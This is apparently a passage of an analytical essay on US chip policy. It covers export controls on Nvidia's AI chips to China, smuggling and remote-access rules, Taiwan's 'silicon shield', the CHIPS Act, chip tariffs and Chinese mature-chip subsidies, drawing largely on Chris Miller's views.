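In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It preferred separate deals, including one for very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Heim liked that the Emirati deal would have American companies such as Microsoft run the computers and rent them out. This would let the companies keep some control over who used the computers, which they would lose by selling them.

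Miller's main contribution to this debate is to ask which layer of the industry Washington should restrict. Selling lithography machines to China helps ASML but exposes TSMC to more Chinese competition, and selling AI chips there helps Nvidia but does the same to American AI and cloud companies. The industry therefore has no single view on export controls.

The first test was the H20, which the administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again in July. In August it agreed to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent. On ChinaTalk that month, Heim opposed the sales outright, pointing out that a million H20s would be five times Huawei's expected output for the year. Miller was more guarded, saying that both sides of the debate wanted the United States to lead in AI but disagreed about how. He spent most of the conversation asking what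 Chinese companies would buy and how dependent they would become.

He took a clearer position in December 2025, after Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. According to the headline of his *Washington Post* article, such access "puts national security and U.S. AI industry at risk". He argued, according to a summary by his speakers' bureau, that more of the American AI industry now saw unrestricted sales as a threat to its business as well as to security. In August he had remarked that the big cloud companies were staying silent although they had a lot to lose. Heim's explanation was that they needed Nvidia's chips and did not want to anger its chief executive, Jensen Huang. By December, Microsoft, Amazon and the AI company Anthropic were publicly backing a bill to limit exports.

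Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, suggest that the policy changes so often because companies now have more reason to lobby against controls. In 1960 the US government paid for 65 percent of the country's research and development, so companies put up with its limits on sales to the Soviet bloc. By 2024 its share had fallen to 19 percent. China accounted for more than a fifth of Nvidia's sales in 2022. To reduce the incentive to lobby, they propose compensating affected companies with research tax credits.

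### The case for selling

Huang has argued for years that the controls damage American technological leadership. Much of the case for selling chips to China rests on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. A company that has written its code for CUDA has to rework much of it before switching to Huawei. While Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer users to find faults in its software and less revenue to spend on fixing them. Lutnick said he wanted China addicted to American technology. Supporters of sales argue that cutting China off would give Huawei a captive market.

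Miller asks how addicted China could become, and whether Washington could ever use that addiction. Dependence on EUV machines gives strong leverage because developing a replacement takes a decade or more. Heim thinks dependence on CUDA gives much less, since a company has to switch only once, and Google has already moved much of its AI work to chips it designed itself. He also points to Volkswagen, whose long success in China did not stop the Chinese carmaker BYD from overtaking it.

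Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a broader case against the controls in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, published in November 2026. He rejects the idea that AI is a weapon or a race with a finish line, arguing that most of its uses are civilian and that American companies lead because they compete in open markets. He compares the controls to Washington's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which it abandoned after businesses and civil society groups fought it. The comparison is imperfect, because advanced chips are far harder to copy than encryption software. Mueller also sees AI companies' support for the controls as protectionism, while Miller cites it as evidence that chip sales hurt American competitiveness. Both could be right, since a rule that protects American AI companies from Chinese rivals also protects their profits.

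Miller again responds to the charge that controls create a Chinese rival by arguing that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency, under way since 2014, came first. Beijing's behaviour in 2025 seems to support him. Within weeks of Washington allowing H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over a suspected "kill switch", and state television warned of hidden access. Miller gave three possible and compatible reasons: genuine paranoia, a wish to steer buyers towards Huawei, and pressure on Nvidia to lobby Washington for more. He noted that Nvidia might win American approval and then fail to get China's. In September, according to a report Mueller cites, China told its technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips.

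Selling American chips to China won't create much dependence if Beijing turns them away. But Beijing did so after three years of controls and a sudden ban on the H20 itself, which gave Chinese officials fresh reasons to distrust American supply. Beijing's early start also doesn't show that Alibaba or Tencent, which had strong commercial reasons to prefer Nvidia, would have helped Huawei without the threat of being cut off. Mueller's argument is strongest here, but it matters less in the short run than he implies, because Huawei can't make enough chips to serve all those customers.

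### Smuggling, rented chips and the law in December 2026

Miller wrote in July 2025 that enforcement had been much weaker than most observers expected. Cases since then support this. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the illegal sale of 130 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is only about a thousand chips. In a larger American case, authorities accuse a California business owner of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

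The Megaspeed case is bigger still. Grunewald writes that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American investigators also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

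Although smuggling chips was always illegal, Chinese users could still rent them through foreign cloud services. Heim described this as perfectly legal in August 2025 and even recommended it as an alternative to selling chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule that closed this loophole on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

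Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires exporters to obtain a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

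Mueller predicted that controls on computing power would keep spreading through the digital economy, and this rule is a good example. For now, it also answers Miller's question about layers, since Washington now restricts tools, chips and rented computing together. On CNBC on November 13, Miller discussed what his think tank, AEI, called the "shortfalls" of Nvidia's checks on its China business. In early December, AEI published *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026), which asks whether Huang will still support China's AI ambitions now that he is back.

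### How far the controls hold China back

According to Regan's paraphrase, Miller suggested in his February 2026 lecture that without controls China might already be a global leader in AI. This sounds stronger than Miller's 2025 finding that Chinese models had not seriously slowed. The difference may partly depend on what "leader" means, since Miller also found in the 2025 essay that the controls had a large effect on China's infrastructure abroad.

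Miller also measured the effect inconsistently in 2025, comparing China's chips with what it would have achieved without controls but its models with American ones. Chinese models could be close behind American ones and still be worse than they would have been with unlimited chips. Bloomfield and Gordon put the gap in mid-2026 at only a few months and say that American chips helped Chinese developers narrow it. If so, Chinese success partly reflects leaks and legal sales, and shows less about what a strictly enforced ban would do. The earlier evidence is therefore compatible with the lecture's claim but does not establish it.

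In June 2026 Miller said China underspends by choice. He had hinted at this on ChinaTalk the previous August, when he said Xi Jinping did not seem very convinced of AI's importance. His evidence was that SMIC was still using its scarce 7-nanometre production to make large numbers of smartphone chips, which would make little sense in a race for a technology that will define the future. McGuire puts the number at more than 50 million a year.

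A rough calculation shows how much that choice reduces AI chip output. Suppose one AI processor takes as much silicon as ten phone chips. The silicon for 50 million phone chips would then yield 5 million processors if nothing went wrong. At rates McGuire considers generous, 30 percent of the processors would work and 75 percent of the packages would survive assembly. With two processors in each package, SMIC would gain a little over 560,000 AI chips a year, provided it could find enough memory. That would nearly double Huawei's planned output for 2026. China would still be far behind Nvidia, which according to McGuire was making about 5 million chips in 2025, each five or six times as good.

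Beijing could have considerably more computing power if it chose to spend more, but not enough to catch up without foreign tools or chips. Low spending may partly result from the export controls, because a data centre is a worse investment when the only chips on open sale are inferior. Chinese companies have been willing to spend. They rented computing power from Megaspeed and, according to Heim, were buying H20 chips by the million in 2025 while their government warned against doing so.

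## Taiwan, subsidies and where chips are made

Most of the AI chips that Washington is trying to keep from China come from fabs in Taiwan, about 100 miles off the Chinese coast, and American companies depend on the same fabs. In 2022 the United States made about 10 percent of the world's chips but virtually none at 10 nanometres or below, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington. Miller told Noahpinion in 2023 that if a crisis broke out in East Asia, Americans would look "ten times as naive" as the Germans who had relied on Russian gas from the Nord Stream pipeline, because the economic damage would be far worse.

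Chips are harder to replace than gas. Germany found other suppliers to replace Russian gas within about a year, at great expense, because Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers. Chip designs can't move between factories as easily. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the office that awards CHIPS Act grants, said in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that it takes two to three years to qualify a product at a new fab, after the fab is built. The comparison is also less fair because Germany was buying from the government that later cut it off, while Taiwan is a friendly supplier that somebody else might attack.

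A US government analysis estimated that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cost the world economy up to $2.5 trillion, and Bloomberg estimated $5 trillion. Nobody can test these figures, but the chip shortages during the pandemic give some idea of the scale. Carmakers reported losing several hundred billion dollars in sales, often because they lacked a single kind of cheap chip.

### The silicon shield

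Some people think this dependence protects Taiwan, an argument known as the "silicon shield." In one version, China holds back because an attack would wreck its own chip supply. More than half of Taiwan's chip exports, worth $90 billion, went to China in 2023, according to Miller's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025). In the other version, the United States and its allies defend Taiwan because they need its chips too.

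In *Foundational Chips*, his written testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP in June 2024, Miller described a "mutually assured economic destruction" that many analysts hope will keep the peace. He warned that China was weakening it by learning to make its own mature chips. If American manufacturers also came to rely on those chips, China would have less to lose from a war and the United States would have more to lose.

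He seems to put little trust in economic deterrence in general. In 2023 he pointed out that the threat of sanctions had not stopped Russia from invading Ukraine. In the early 2026 ChinaTalk conversation, he said the previous year suggested that China would accept more economic pain than the United States. If he is right, Taiwan can't count on the prospect of economic harm to deter Beijing.

American policy may also be weakening the shield. Export controls already stop TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese companies, so China has less to lose. As the United States makes more of its advanced chips at home, it also needs Taiwan less. Miller estimated in 2024 that American output in 2030 would roughly meet the needs of data centres, telecoms and other critical infrastructure, though a crisis would still disrupt production of phones and other consumer electronics. He presented the new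 fabs as insurance and did not discuss whether they might make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan.

### Why American fabs cost more

Tools make up 70 percent of a leading-edge fab's cost and are priced the same everywhere, so most of the American cost disadvantage must come from the other 30 percent, or from taxes. Miller told Noahpinion that construction costs much more in the United States than in Taiwan, and that power, water and land widen the gap. He thought wages mattered less, because Taiwan and South Korea pay their engineers reasonably well. He also said that environmental permits made American fabs slower to build than European ones, and that American contractors were out of practice.

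Suppose a fab costs $10 billion in Taiwan, including $7 billion for tools, and everything except the tools costs twice as much in Arizona. The Arizona fab would cost $13 billion. A tax credit for 25 percent of the investment would bring that down to $9.75 billion, slightly below the cost in Taiwan. This assumes the credit applies to every cost and ignores running costs and any help from Taiwan's government, but it shows why Miller called tax treatment "a many-billion-dollar question".

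Miller and Kim disagree somewhat about foreign subsidies. Miller wrote in 2024 that they were partly why chipmaking had left the United States. He cited an OECD study that found at least two American companies had received more from a foreign government than from their own between 2014 and 2018. Kim thinks people overestimate what Taiwan and South Korea pay towards fabs. He thinks the main attraction of building there is a stable business environment, with fewer permits and more predictable requirements, which grants alone would not create in the United States.

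### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants and a 25 percent tax credit, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. Companies competed for the grants, but any company that built a qualifying plant could claim the credit. By August 2024 the government had allocated about $28 billion of the grant money to leading-edge fabs in preliminary deals, according to The Diplomat's *The US CHIPS Act 2 Years Later* (2024). Miller told Congress that grants would generally cover only about 10 percent of a project's cost, so the credit is now usually worth much more than the grant. He wanted Congress to make the credit permanent, because the original law ended it after 2026.

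In April 2024 Miller called the act "surprisingly successful so far" in a *Financial Times* column, which The Irish Times reprinted as *The US Chips Act has not only been a success* (2024). Companies had announced $327 billion of investment over ten years, and construction of electronics factories had risen fifteenfold. He thought few, if any, of these projects would have happened without the act. But TSMC's first Arizona fab had not yet started volume production, so he was judging the act by announced investment and factory construction.

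In an article republished by the speakers' bureau WWSG, the programme's former director says that announced investment has passed $500 billion and that all five leading-edge chipmakers are building in the United States. Critics point to Intel, which received one of the largest awards and then announced in 2024 that it would lay off 15 percent of its staff. American Compass' *Chipping Away* replies that opponents of the act earlier complained that chip companies were too profitable to need help.

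Kim expects less from the money. The industry invests about $150 billion a year. When national security officials asked whether $39 billion could end American dependence on China and Taiwan, he said no, and that even $3 trillion would only "maybe" be enough. He would rather measure how quickly production could recover after a disruption. Having one American fab already qualified to make a product, he said, would shorten that recovery by years. Miller agreed that $3 trillion was too much but worried that a country prepared only for peace would have to back down early in a crisis.

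Miller's 2023 expectations about particular companies have held up unevenly. He noted that Intel planned to catch up with TSMC by 2025 and had so far met every technical target, but he did not promise that the plan would work. Intel started volume production on its new 18A process in Arizona in late 2025. By then, however, it was paying TSMC to make some of its best processors, and the US government had taken a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Meeting technical targets turned out to be a poor guide to whether Intel could win customers.

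He also said that TSMC's Arizona plant would stay one generation behind Taiwan and would not make iPhone processors. The plant was about one generation behind when it opened, making 4-nanometre chips while Taiwan made 3-nanometre ones, but the gap widened when TSMC started 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2025. He was wrong about iPhone processors, at least for older phones, because the plant reportedly began making the A16, the processor in the 2022 iPhone 14 Pro, in 2024. Kim said in early 2026 that the plant's 4-nanometre yields, the share of chips that work, were competitive. Yield was probably a more important test, since many people had doubted that TSMC could manufacture efficiently in the United States.

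Miller wanted several changes that the act did not make. He argued that Washington should accept South Korean and Taiwanese safety and construction rules for fabs, so that companies could copy their existing designs, and should set strict deadlines for permits. He proposed a fast visa for chip workers, including a programme aimed at Chinese engineers. Kim's account of Korean workers shackled and deported from Georgia suggests that immigration policy has instead become stricter. Because large companies can pay for their own research, Miller also wanted research money to help start-ups turn ideas into test chips, for instance by giving them access to expensive tools.

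### Tariffs on chips

Miller first objects that a broad chip tariff would miss the chips inside other imported goods, because customs officials classify a phone from China as a phone. He estimates that the United States consumed about $156 billion of chips in 2024 but imported only $40 billion as separate chips. After also subtracting American production, he arrives at about $50 billion of "hidden" imports. This is probably too low, because he leaves out American chip exports, which were $44 billion in 2023. Accounting for them would bring the hidden imports closer to $100 billion and strengthen his argument.

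A tariff on chips alone would therefore hit the wrong companies. Some of the $40 billion is chips that Intel or Texas Instruments made in the United States and sent to Malaysia or Costa Rica for packaging. Most of the rest goes into cars, medical devices and other goods that Americans assemble. Suppose factories in Ohio and Mexico each put $100 worth of foreign chips into the same machine. A 25 percent chip tariff adds $25 to the Ohio factory's costs and nothing to the Mexican factory's, even if both sell to Americans. The easiest way to avoid the tariff is to move assembly to Mexico.

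In *A Better Way to Handle China Tariffs* (2025), written for *Barron's*, Miller proposed using the threat of tariffs to get a deal with allies. They would get tariff relief in return for investing more in the United States and joining it in restricting subsidised Chinese chips. If the United States acted alone, its manufacturers would be at a disadvantage because European and Japanese rivals could still buy cheap Chinese chips.

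The tariff that took effect in January 2026 is narrower than he feared. It is a 25 percent duty on certain advanced logic chips and related computer products, imposed under Section 232, which allows import restrictions on national security grounds. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exemptions, including data centres, consumer electronics and research. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion worth of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, largely because of the data-centre exemption. At the full rate, importers would have owed about $36 billion.

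The Commerce Department was due to report on the data-centre exemption by July 1 but had published nothing by late August. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a "targeted" policy was coming, under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). That resembles Miller's offer of tariff relief for investment, without the joint action against Chinese subsidies. The January tariff was still in place in late November, when Washington proposed tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity. 안 (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reports that the proposal leaves out chips because Section 232 already covers them. Chinese chips face separate tariffs, which the first Trump administration introduced and Biden raised.

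### Mature chips

Miller's 2024 testimony covered chips made at 22 nanometres or above, which he calls "foundational". A new car can contain a thousand of them. At most of these process nodes, Chinese firms made a quarter or less of the world's supply, but a third of all fab capacity under construction was in China. He expected a glut because many Chinese chipmakers are partly state-owned and their managers gain more from building fabs than from making a profit. SMIC's co-chief executive had predicted excess capacity and then announced an 18 percent increase in investment.

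The immediate danger, he told the committee, was that Western companies would stop investing. Investors were already pressing American chipmakers to spend less. In 2025 he gave the example of Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon carbide chips that was preparing for bankruptcy as subsidised Chinese rivals expanded. A later danger was that Beijing could cut off manufacturers that had come to depend on Chinese chips. Something similar happened in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and carmakers on several continents ran short of very cheap parts.

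ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) quotes Miller as saying that China "has probably invested the equivalent of [America's] CHIPS Act virtually every year since 2014". The Act's grants alone total $39 billion, which would put China's spending at about $390 billion over ten years. ITIF also cites a US Commerce Department estimate of $150 billion over a decade, which is still almost four times the American grants. Miller includes spending by provinces and cities, which may explain some of the difference, and he told Congress that Chinese subsidies were too opaque to measure precisely.

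He offered Congress five options:

- Keep Chinese chips out of critical systems such as power grids, data centres and hospitals.
- Expand production in the United States and allied countries through tax cuts, lighter regulation or subsidies.
- Impose sanctions or export controls on Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC.
- Restrict the tools, materials and software those chipmakers import.
- Tax Chinese chips inside imported goods.

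Most of these have a timing problem. A sudden ban on tools could cause shortages for Western companies that use SMIC's chips, while a gradual one would give China time to replace the tools. In 2024 Miller also doubted that a tax on chips inside other goods would work unless the rate was very high, and he warned that it would be complicated to administer. But ChinaTalk's *Filling the Foundational Chip Gap* argues that such a tax could change what manufacturers buy without raising consumer prices much, because mature chips are so cheap. By July 2025 Miller was recommending that Washington consider this kind of tax on Chinese chips.

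The main counterargument is that cheap chips are good for the companies that buy them. Miller acknowledged that buyers welcomed Chinese competition because it forced Western chipmakers to cut prices, and that they had a "valid concern" about badly designed rules causing shortages. The savings are certain and immediate, while a cutoff might never happen. But Nexperia's customers found that a cheap part can still be hard to replace.

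### Europe and India

The European Union's 2023 Chips Act aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production from 10 to 20 percent by 2030. In an October 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Miller and John Allen said Europe would miss the target by a wide margin and called a purely European supply chain "a fantasy". They wanted governments to build on companies that make no chips, such as ASML and the German chemicals firm Merck, and on the Belgian research institute IMEC. They thought the biggest problem was weak demand, because Europe has few large AI companies or data centres to buy advanced chips. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Fab is Not Enough* (2026) also says the target is failing, but it isn't independent support because Allen is connected with the institute.

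The supply test from Miller's 2026 lecture supports the same conclusion. According to Regan, Miller said the United States should build capacity where a shortage would be most dangerous and other sources hardest to find. By that standard, doubling Europe's output of ordinary chips achieves less than protecting ASML, which nobody can replace. Miller's advice that Europe should rely more on American data centres and AI fits the test less well, because it would deepen Europe's dependence on one country, whose government was threatening European chipmakers with tariffs at the time.

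*Chip War* has little on India, which announced about $10 billion in chip incentives in 2021. India's first large commercial fab, a joint project of Tata and Taiwan's Powerchip, plans to make chips at 28 nanometres and older. Several other projects, including one by Micron, are packaging plants. Miller describes packaging as easier and more labour-intensive than making chips, so India could probably expand it sooner. Packaging plants in India would also be more useful to the United States than another source of 28-nanometre chips, because the United States has hardly any packaging plants of its own.
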